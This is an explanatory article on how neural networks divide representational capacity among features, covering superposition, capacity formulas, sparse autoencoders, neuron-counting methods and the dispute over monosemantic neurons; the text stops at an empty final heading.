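# Mapping how neural networks allocate representational resources

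## What it means for a network to devote resources to something

A cortical homunculus is a drawing of the human body in which the size of each part reflects how much of the brain's surface serves it. The hands, lips and tongue are greatly enlarged. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Edwin Boldrey published the first one in 1937. *A little man of some importance* (Catani, 2017) recounts that, to make it, Penfield operated on 126 patients who stayed awake under local anaesthesia, stimulated points on the cortex (the brain's outer sheet) with an electric current, and noted which part of the body moved or tingled. The size of each part in the drawing depends on how richly nerves supply it, rather than on its actual size, and people can tell two nearby touches apart more easily on the enlarged parts.

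A trained artificial neural network has a fixed number of internal elements, and more of them respond to some things than to others. An image classifier might have dozens that respond to dogs and only a handful that respond to cats. Researchers who study the insides of these networks would like to draw a network's homunculus, showing which things take up a lot of room in it and which take up little.

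The original drawing also shows how such maps mislead. Penfield and Boldrey had three measures for each body part: the area of cortex, its length along the groove that separates the movement and touch regions, and the number of points at which stimulation had worked. They scaled the drawing by length, but textbooks later presented it as if it showed area. When Catani redrew it by area, the arm was much closer in size to the hand. The regions for different body parts also overlapped heavily in the original data, which the drawing leaves out. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans to show that regions for planning whole-body action interrupt the classic map. Penfield warned readers against making too much of the figure's "shape and comparative size".

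### Layers, units and features

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations, grouped into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. A layer is made up of *units*, which many researchers call neurons. A unit usually multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A popular choice is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. A layer of 100 units therefore turns a photograph into 100 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space, the layer's activation space.

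Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Engineers don't assign units to dogs, so saying that a network "devotes" 40 units to dogs means that 40 of its units respond to dogs after training.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for features in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found units that respond to curves at one particular orientation, and a unit deeper in the network that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. But a feature need not have a unit to itself. More generally it is a direction in activation space, which means a particular weighted combination of units: "dog" might be the direction in which units 3, 17 and 60 all rise together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the layer's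 activations as a sum of such directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, f₁ is how strongly the first feature is present in the input, and w₁ is that feature's direction. This picture fits many observed features, though perhaps not all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes representations of days and months that lie on a circle in two dimensions. Researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one feature or several simpler ones packed together.

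In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons in language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest model had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 2 million, but these are spread over all the layers, so any single layer has far fewer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a mismatch between the room in each layer, which is thousands of dimensions, and the millions of distinct concepts that a network seems to have learned.

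A space of 100 dimensions holds at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, so a 101st feature has to overlap with some of the others. Precision sets a second limit. Suppose every activation lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer can only distinguish values in steps of 0.1. Each unit then has 21 distinguishable values, and a layer of 100 units has 21¹⁰⁰ distinguishable states. Shi and colleagues point out that rearranging the feature directions cannot increase this number.

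Some features get a neuron of their own, others share neurons, and others are not represented. A first guess about which features get the most resources comes from neuroscience, where many researchers hold that a good code fits the statistics of what the animal senses. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that, on this view, an efficient code should give more resources to more frequent stimuli.

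### Size, distortion and redundancy

"More resources" can mean several things, and a hypothetical example helps separate them. An image classifier might have a layer of 100 units, 40 of which respond to dogs and 10 to cats.

The simplest quantity is size. A *share* is the fraction of a layer's resources that goes to one input or concept, and it is meaningful only if we specify what is being counted. In an artificial example where dogs get 40% of a layer's units and cats get 10%, the ratio of their shares is 4 to 1. Such an imbalance is plausible, since ImageNet, the photo collection used to train InceptionV1, has 1,000 categories, and more than 100 of them are kinds of dog.

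Suppose we record the 40 dog units while the network is shown thousands of dog photographs. Their activations vary together, so we can work out all 40 from just five quantities, such as size, coat length and ear shape. The dog units therefore vary in only five independent ways. The same test on the ten cat units also gives five. Most of the dog units repeat what other units already carry, which is called *redundancy*. Dogs and cats have equal shares of the representation if we count independent dimensions instead of units.

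| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Units that respond | 40 | 10 |
| Independent ways of varying | 5 | 5 |
| Units per independent way | 8 | 2 |

The 4 to 1 and 1 to 1 ratios are both right, for different questions. Repeated units can be useful because, if each unit carries some random noise of its own, averaging over eight units removes more of it than averaging over two. With equal and unrelated noise in every unit, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so the network could read each dog property about twice as precisely as each cat property (√8 against √2). The extra dog units then add precision but no new kind of information about dogs.

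*Distortion* is unequal sensitivity across a range of inputs, so that equal changes in the input cause unequal changes in the representation. In the dog example, suppose two common breeds differ in appearance as much as two rare breeds do. In the layer's activation space, the common pair is 6 apart and the rare pair is 2 apart, so the layer separates the common breeds well but barely separates the rare ones. Counting units or dimensions would not reveal this, because the same 40 units and five dimensions represent all four breeds.

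Something like this happens in real networks. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on ten categories of photographs, with 5,000 images in each of seven categories and fewer in the other three. The last layer of such a network holds one list of weights for each category, which they treated as a direction. The angles between the directions for the three rare categories were smaller than those between the common ones. As the imbalance grew, the rare categories' angles kept shrinking, and they reached zero at a finite ratio of common to rare images, so the last layer could no longer tell the rare categories apart. Fang and colleagues had predicted this effect, which they call minority collapse, from a simplified mathematical model before they saw it in experiments.

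*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the idea to networks that learn by comparing examples. It proves that, for one standard training objective of this kind, the best possible solution merges all the rare categories into one point if a single category makes up about 93% of the data and the others divide the rest equally. These results concern separate categories, whereas distortion in the strict sense applies to a continuous range such as size or orientation. The effect is closely related, because things that were rare in training end up close together.

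The homunculus combines size and distortion, because in the touch map more cortex goes with finer discrimination on the skin. It does not show redundancy. In an artificial network, size, distortion and redundancy can vary independently, so researchers have to measure each one separately.

### Overlapping features

The example assumed that we can tell which units are dog units, but often we can't. InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called a *polysemantic neuron*, and a unit that responds to only one is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a count of units ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a unit like this one belongs to the cats' share or the cars'.

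The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. A single number is +1 when a dog is present, −1 when a car is present and 0 when neither is. A later layer can read positive values as "dog" and negative values as "car". This fails only when both are present, because the values cancel to 0 and neither is detected. If dogs and cars each appear independently in 1% of photographs, both appear in one photograph out of 10,000. Such errors, known as interference, are rare when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and frequent when features often appear together.

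How much of each feature can be recovered also depends on how one reads the number. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature here, but the best linear readout (one that only multiplies and adds) recovers only 50%. A poor score on a linear test therefore does not prove that a feature is missing.

If features outnumber units, some units must be polysemantic, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains. But units can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them. Two features can lie at right angles to each other while each runs diagonally across the same two units. Both units then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap or interfere. The cat-and-car unit therefore suggests superposition but does not prove it.

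To count features that share units, researchers must first separate them, and the most widely used tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary direction, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those numbers, to rebuild the activations. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and too much activity in the list, so that nearly all of the numbers are zero for any one input. Ideally, each dictionary direction then corresponds to one recognisable feature.

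In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this to a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active for any given token (a word or piece of a word). One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Counting dictionary entries about dogs has its own problems, even though it seems better than counting dog units. About 65% of the 34 million entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the team describe their set of features as incomplete. An SAE also always returns some dictionary, so getting one doesn't show that its entries are the features the network uses.

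### The order of work

Mapping a network's resources starts with choosing what to count, such as units, independent dimensions or dictionary entries. This choice can decide the result, as it did for the homunculus's arm and for the 4 to 1 ratio above. Shi and colleagues found seven different quantities in discussions of "capacity". Some are counts of directions, others are counts of distinguishable messages, and one concerns how many functions a network can compute.

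The next step is to measure how large a share of the network's resources each thing has, where along a range the network distinguishes values finely or coarsely, and how much of each share is repetition.

The result then needs a test, because a large share does not by itself show an important role. A layer can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. The usual test is *ablation*, which means switching off units or directions to see what the network can no longer do. Redundancy complicates this test. In the invented layer, switching off ten of the 40 dog units might barely affect the recognition of dogs, because the other 30 could carry the same five properties, while switching off ten cat units would remove every unit that responds to cats.

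The last step is to compare networks, since a map of one network might only reflect the random weights it started with. Dravid and colleagues ran the same inputs through separately trained models and looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, that were each other's closest match. They found many such pairs, but hardly any in untrained networks. So at least part of what individual neurons represent comes from what the network learned.

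## Why some features get more room than others

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network, so it is hard to check why some features get more room than others. Most of the theory comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers choose the features and set how often each one appears and how much it matters. Toy models give a rough idea of what to expect from a map of a real network, though their results differ on some points.

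### A toy model with known features

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model that many later studies start from. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number has a fixed chance of being zero (the feature's sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which multiplies the network's error on that feature.

The network compresses this list into a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. With 20 features and five units, it works like this:

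1. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, here a list of five weights. As before, the layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
2. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. It then adds a constant and applies a ReLU.
3. The loss, or total error, is the sum over all features of importance × (true value − rebuilt value)². Training adjusts the directions and the constants to make it small.

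For two directions of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When it isn't zero, the features those directions represent interfere, because the presence of one changes the readout of the other.

Representing an extra feature therefore reduces the error on that feature but can add interference with the others. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, where the benefit of representing more than five features never outweighs the interference. It kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, regardless of sparsity. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but represented more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features began to share dimensions first, followed by the most important ones.

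The ReLU makes this possible by removing negative interference. When dogs and cars share one unit, as in the earlier example, a photograph of a dog gives the car readout a value of −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Shi and colleagues calculate how much this helps for features that are either on or off. If each feature appears independently in a fraction p of inputs, storing one and dropping the other gives an average squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², because both readouts fail when the features appear together. At p = 1%, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

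A feature in this model usually gets its own dimension, shares one, or gets none, and the change between these outcomes tends to be abrupt. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's calculation of another outcome for two features in one dimension. When both features are important and rarely absent, their directions can line up, so the network stores only a blend of the two.

### A feature's fraction of a dimension

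Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, express these outcomes as a single number. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including feature i itself. The numerator reflects how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator grows with every overlap. A feature at right angles to all the others gets 1, and one whose weights are all zero gets 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had already introduced this quantity as "feature dimensionality". Their formula looks different, but Shi and colleagues show that multiplying its numerator and denominator by the squared length of wᵢ gives the one above.

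For example, in a layer with two units and three features, "cat" could have the first unit's axis to itself, while "dog" and "car" point in opposite directions along the second.

| Feature | Direction | Squared dot products with cat, dog and car | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Car | (0, −1) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |

The same two units can also hold five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction has two neighbours 72° away, with a dot product of 0.309, and two directions 144° away, with a dot product of −0.809. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so every feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 2/5.

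In both cases the capacities add up to 2, the number of units. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, but it can be lower. For example, if a two-unit layer holds only two features and their directions are 45° apart, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. The total is 4/3, and the other two thirds of a dimension is lost to overlap that perpendicular directions would avoid.

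Capacity depends on length as well as angle. If "car" shrinks to half its length, at (0, −0.5), its capacity falls to 0.2 and that of "dog" rises to 0.8. Rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity the same, so a feature's capacity doesn't depend on whether it lines up with an individual unit.

Elhage and colleagues calculated these fractions for a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 units. As they varied the sparsity, the fractions clustered at a few values, including 1/2 (opposed pairs), 2/3 (three directions 120° apart in a plane), 3/4 (the corners of a tetrahedron) and 2/5 (the corners of a pentagon). They suspected that such regular shapes were at least partly specific to their toy model.

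### Dividing a fixed budget

Total capacity is limited, so giving more to one feature eventually leaves less for others. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more for dogs than for cars, the network would do better with some of the cars' capacity moved to dogs. At the best division, no such move helps, so every partly represented feature must have the same marginal return (the reduction in loss from a tiny amount of extra capacity).

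The most important features can have a higher marginal return than this, because they already have a full dimension and can't take any more. The least important ones can have a lower return, and they get nothing.

Whether any features share capacity depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the benefit shrinks, it makes sense to spread capacity across features. If it grows, the best division gives each feature either all the capacity it can use or none.

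To work out actual shares, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose units square their inputs, which makes the mathematics solvable. Its task is to output v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis k, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features tend to have more. For k above 3, the best capacity is

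Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. The number λ is the same for every feature, and its value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For k of 3 or less, the most important features get a dimension each until the dimensions run out.

Suppose that four features with importances of 10, 7, 5 and 3 have to fit into two dimensions. Each is zero on some inputs and otherwise equals +c or −c with equal probability. The kurtosis is then 1 divided by the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active, and the formula gives these capacities:

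| Inputs on which each feature is active | Kurtosis | Importance 10 | Importance 7 | Importance 5 | Importance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

When the features are active on 20% of inputs, λ is 8. The marginal return is 200 for the most important feature, which is already at its limit, 128 for each of the two features that share a dimension, and 72 for the feature that gets nothing.

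A feature's share of capacity also need not be proportional to its importance. Features with importances of 7 and 5 get capacities in a ratio of 3 to 1 when they are active on 20% of inputs, but only about 1.5 to 1 when they are active on 5%. The feature with an importance of 3 gets no capacity in two of the three cases, although the network would make fewer errors if that feature had some. So a feature missing from a map may still be useful for the task.

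The rule of equal marginal returns applies to other networks as long as extra capacity never increases the loss and the network can reach every possible division of the budget. The threshold at a kurtosis of 3, however, is specific to the squaring model. Scherlis and colleagues repeated their experiments with ReLU units and with GELU units (a smoother relative of the ReLU) and found the same overall pattern.

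In the model of Elhage and colleagues, however, capacities tended to stick near 1/2, presumably because features formed opposed pairs. When six features had to fit into three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. So the prediction that the most important features get a dimension to themselves holds in only some toy models.

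How often a feature appears also affects how much room it gets. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and then changed how often one of them appeared. When it became more frequent, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more room. When it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs, which gave the other four features half a dimension each and the rare feature nothing. Neuroscience would similarly predict more resources for frequent stimuli, but here the rare feature was lost suddenly.

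### Dropping rare features or crowding them in

In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adds this pattern to the toy model by making some features appear far more often than others. The paper distinguishes weak superposition, where the network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, where the network represents all features, with overlapping directions.

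Liu and colleagues found that they could change how many features a network represented by adjusting weight decay, without changing the data. Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With enough of it, the directions of rare features shrank to almost nothing. When they replaced it with a rule that pushed every direction towards a length of 1, the network represented nearly all the features. A feature's share therefore depends on training settings as well as its frequency, and those settings can determine whether the network represents it at all.

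In weak superposition, most of the loss comes from the missing features, so it depends on how often they appear. In strong superposition, the layer represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between their directions. When a layer of width m holds many more than m directions, the typical dot product between two of them is about 1/√m, or roughly 0.03 for a layer of 1,000 units. The loss depends on the square of this, 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, though not for the most uneven ones.

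Frequent features still had an advantage in strong superposition. Their directions were longer and overlapped less than those of rare features. In a layer of m units, the favoured group contained around m²/2 features, or 1,250 for a layer of 50 units. But each feature's share of capacity can be tiny. If a layer of 1,000 units represents 50,000 features, their average capacity can't be more than 0.02, because the total can't exceed 1,000.

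Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last weight matrix, which turns the model's final activations into a prediction of the next token. The squared overlaps between these directions shrank roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. They concluded that these models are in strong superposition, but didn't study why the models reach it without a special rule to lengthen the directions.

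The overlap measurements are fairly direct, but they concern tokens, which researchers can list in advance, not the concepts in a model's middle layers. The evidence linking overlap to the loss is weaker, because part of the loss comes from the processing between the first and last layers, and the explanation works only if that part shrinks similarly with width. Shi and colleagues consider the connection empirical and say its mechanism is not yet established. If strong superposition does extend to concepts, a map of a language model should have few true gaps, and rare concepts would have small, crowded shares.

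### Storing features and computing with them

A layer that only has to record which few features are present needs very few neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But networks also have to compute new features from existing ones, such as whether a photograph contains both a dog and a car.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features in superposition takes many more neurons than only representing them. In their main example, the inputs are on-off features, only a few of which are on at once, and the network has to compute many new features, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on. A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features, so doubling its width raises the limit slightly less than fourfold.

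The proof works by counting parameter settings. A network of fixed design needs a different setting for each task, so there must be at least as many settings as tasks. One kind of task Adler and Shavit consider is outputting the input features in a chosen order. With 1,000 features there are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, and specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. If each parameter holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 1,067 parameters, or a grid of weights about 33 by 33. The n² in the limit arises because the weights between two layers of n neurons form an n by n grid.

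A more careful version of the argument covers networks that make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to the limit, so the limit can't be tightened much.

The limit applies to a design that must work for every task of a given kind, whereas a trained network has to handle only one, which might be easy. Even so, the gap between storage and computation is a reason not to treat the number of directions in a layer as the number of features it computes. Many of those directions may carry features that are only passing through to later layers.

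### Sharing by accident

In the explanations so far, features share units because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can also become polysemantic when there are more than enough for every feature. Weights are random before training, so each feature affects some units more than others. Training tends to strengthen these differences, so two features that initially affect the same unit most can both end up represented by it.

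As a rough estimate, suppose 100 features each start out strongest on one of 1,000 units, chosen at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit, so we should expect about five pairs to share a unit. With 10,000 units, the expected number falls to about 0.5.

When two features that share a unit often appear together, the sharing causes errors, and training tends to separate them. There may be no such errors if the features never appear together. Shi and colleagues add that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can preserve the overlap.

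Accidental sharing weakens the link between a feature's importance and its share of capacity. If "dog" and "car" point in opposite directions along one unit, each has a capacity of 1/2, even if hundreds of other units are idle. The budget argument can't explain this because it describes the best possible layout, which training doesn't always reach. According to Shi and colleagues, the evidence for accidental sharing comes from simplified settings and some trained models. Lecomte and colleagues called for research on how far networks could avoid polysemanticity and how much performance they would lose by doing so.

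### Why the formula doesn't work directly on real networks

The capacity formula uses the direction of every feature. In a toy model, researchers can read these directions from the weights because they defined the features themselves. In a real network, they have to estimate the features first, and mistakes in that estimate change the calculated capacities. In the layer with cat, dog and car, a researcher who missed "car" would calculate a capacity of 1 for "dog" instead of 1/2. A researcher who listed "cat" twice would get 1/2 for each copy instead of 1 for the feature.

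A complete list of directions still wouldn't be enough, because their lengths depend on how we measure the features. If "car" contributes 6 to a unit's activation, we could describe this as a feature value of 6 and a direction of length 1, or as a value of 2 and a direction of length 3. The toy model avoids this problem because every feature ranges from 0 to 1. A real network has no such common scale, and the scale we choose affects the capacity we calculate. In the earlier example, halving the length of "car" changed its capacity from 0.5 to 0.2.

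Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tried the formula on ordinary networks, using the networks' weights in place of known feature directions. They note that there is no standard way to carry the measure over from the toy model. They found that the capacities could change greatly with a training setting that rescales the network's output. Since the relevant features are generally unknown, they could not check whether a given set of capacities was right.

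Even a correct capacity value describes only the geometry of a layer. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how accurately later layers can recover a feature or whether they use it.

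## Counting neurons, and whether neurons are the right thing to count

The simplest map of a real network is a census of its units, which doesn't require the direction of every feature. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs with labels, such as photographs in which people have outlined every dog, cat and car.
2. Run the inputs through the network and score each unit for each concept. The score measures how closely the unit's activity follows the label.
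3. Set a threshold for the score. A unit above it counts as a detector of that concept.
4. Count the detectors of each concept.

A concept's share is then its number of detectors divided by the number of units in the layer. Different choices at any of these steps can change the share a lot, even for the same network.

### Censuses of image and language models

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this procedure to image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They compiled images labelled with more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. In the layers they studied, each unit has a separate activation for each position in the image. A unit's active area was the 0.5% of positions, across all the images, where its activation was highest. Its score for a concept was the area that was both active and labelled with the concept, divided by the area that was either.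 A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept.

Most scores have to be low because the active area is so small, so a threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, and all of those pixels show dogs. If dogs fill 2% of the pixels, the score is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Another unit is also active on 0.5% of the pixels, but only on sky, which fills 20% of them. Its score is 0.5/20, or 0.025, so it doesn't count as a sky detector even though it never responds to anything else. A rule like this can understate the shares of things that take up a lot of the images.

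Bau and colleagues also compared individual units with random directions in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They randomly rotated the layer's axes, which keeps all the information in the layer but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by about 80%, so the original units matched human concepts much better than random directions did.

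Other directions can still explain a network better than neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's workings less fully than those based on principal components, and people found them harder to understand.

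In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,000 units in the network's first five layers by hand, grouping them by what they respond to. In the first layer, which has 64 units, 44% were Gabor filters (detectors of edges at a particular angle), 42% responded to contrasts between colours, and 14% fit neither group. In the second layer, the largest group, with 27% of the units, responded to coarser edge patterns. Two kinds of Gabor-like units made up 17% and 14%. Merging these two kinds would make them the largest group, at 31%, so the ranking depends on how finely we divide the categories.

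In language models, a concept is often spread over several neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons it takes to detect each one. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the text has some property, such as being in French, and limited each probe to a set number of neurons. A property probably has a dedicated neuron if a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, and is spread out if accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent properties with combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to one property.

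Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) counted neurons by language in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They measured how often each neuron is active in each language and selected the 1% whose activity was most concentrated in one or a few languages. Because they fixed the 1% in advance, their counts can show how language-specific neurons are divided between languages, but not how many a model has in total. The counts also leave out neurons that serve all languages equally, although a model might rely heavily on them to process a given language.

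### How the threshold changes the ranking

Bau and colleagues reported that changing their threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The ranking of concepts within a single network can be less stable. Suppose each unit in a layer of 100 has a score between 0 and 1 for each of three concepts, dogs, cats and cars, and counts only towards the concept with its highest score.

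| Threshold | Dog units | Cat units | Car units | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Dogs |
| 0.7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Cars |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Cats |

Most of the dog units score between 0.5 and 0.7, perhaps because they respond to only some dogs or also respond to wolves. There are few cat units, but all score at least 0.7. At the lowest threshold, there are four times as many dog units as cat units, but at the highest there are only a third as many. The low threshold counts units that carry some information about a concept, while the high threshold counts units that are nearly dedicated to it.

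Low thresholds also let in more chance matches. With 100 units and 1,000 concepts, there are 100,000 scores. If an unrelated unit passes the threshold 1% of the time, the census will contain about 1,000 false matches. Researchers can estimate this number by shuffling the labels and repeating the census. They can also report the counts at several thresholds to show whether a ranking depends on the choice of threshold.

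### The argument that most neurons have one job

Counting neurons makes most sense if each neuron represents one thing. By the early 2020s many researchers had concluded that neurons usually don't, and had turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this was a mistake, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car unit famous, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

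Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes, such as the outline of a cat's pointed face or the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

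Olah and colleagues had looked for something that the cats and cars shared and hadn't found it, so a unit can seem polysemantic just because nobody has thought of the right description. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a vague enough description will fit almost any two things. The V-shape description is more convincing because it also accounts for which other images activate the unit and which don't. For a census, the list of labels therefore matters a great deal. If the list includes cats and cars but not V shapes, the unit will be counted under cats or cars and inflate that label's share.

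Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated. Under superposition, a neuron would instead respond to unrelated things because they rarely appear at the same time.

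He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the retrained version, which had the same size and training data, he considers 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. On this account, a network with little room represents broader categories rather than packing unrelated ones together. The number of car neurons would then partly measure how finely the network divides cars into types.

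### What the 90% figure counts

The language models in this dispute are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block with a wide row of hidden units. Researchers usually mean these units by a language model's "neurons".

In many recent models, each neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate and a value. It passes the gate through a smooth variant of the ReLU and multiplies the result by the value. With a gate of 4, a value of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and a value of −2 gives about −7.9. Since the neuron can respond strongly in both directions, its positive and negative activations can mean different things. Each sign is a *pole* of the neuron, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately.

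In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The share of neurons with a single main job at each pole could be as low as 80%, if the other 10% of poles all belong to different neurons. Even those neurons can have two jobs, one for each sign.

Counting poles also hides one form of superposition. The earlier unit that is +1 for a dog and −1 for a car would show no superposition in Cammarata's count, because each pole represents one feature, even though the two features share a dimension.

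The figures for GPT-2 XL, an older model, seem to show a huge improvement. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. Random error in a sample that size is only about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the difference.

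But the two figures measure different things. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's activations on text. The 1.7% were neurons for which the predictions explained roughly half or more of the variation. The newer figure estimates how many neurons have one main meaning, which a neuron can have even if a short description predicts its exact activations poorly. AI tools for studying neurons have also improved since 2023. The 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less comparable, since it concerns a newer model and counts poles. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

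Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it is a *Titanic* neuron only if we ignore its weak activations. In the samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but he says these samples were relatively small. He included an overall score mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

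### Objections and further tests

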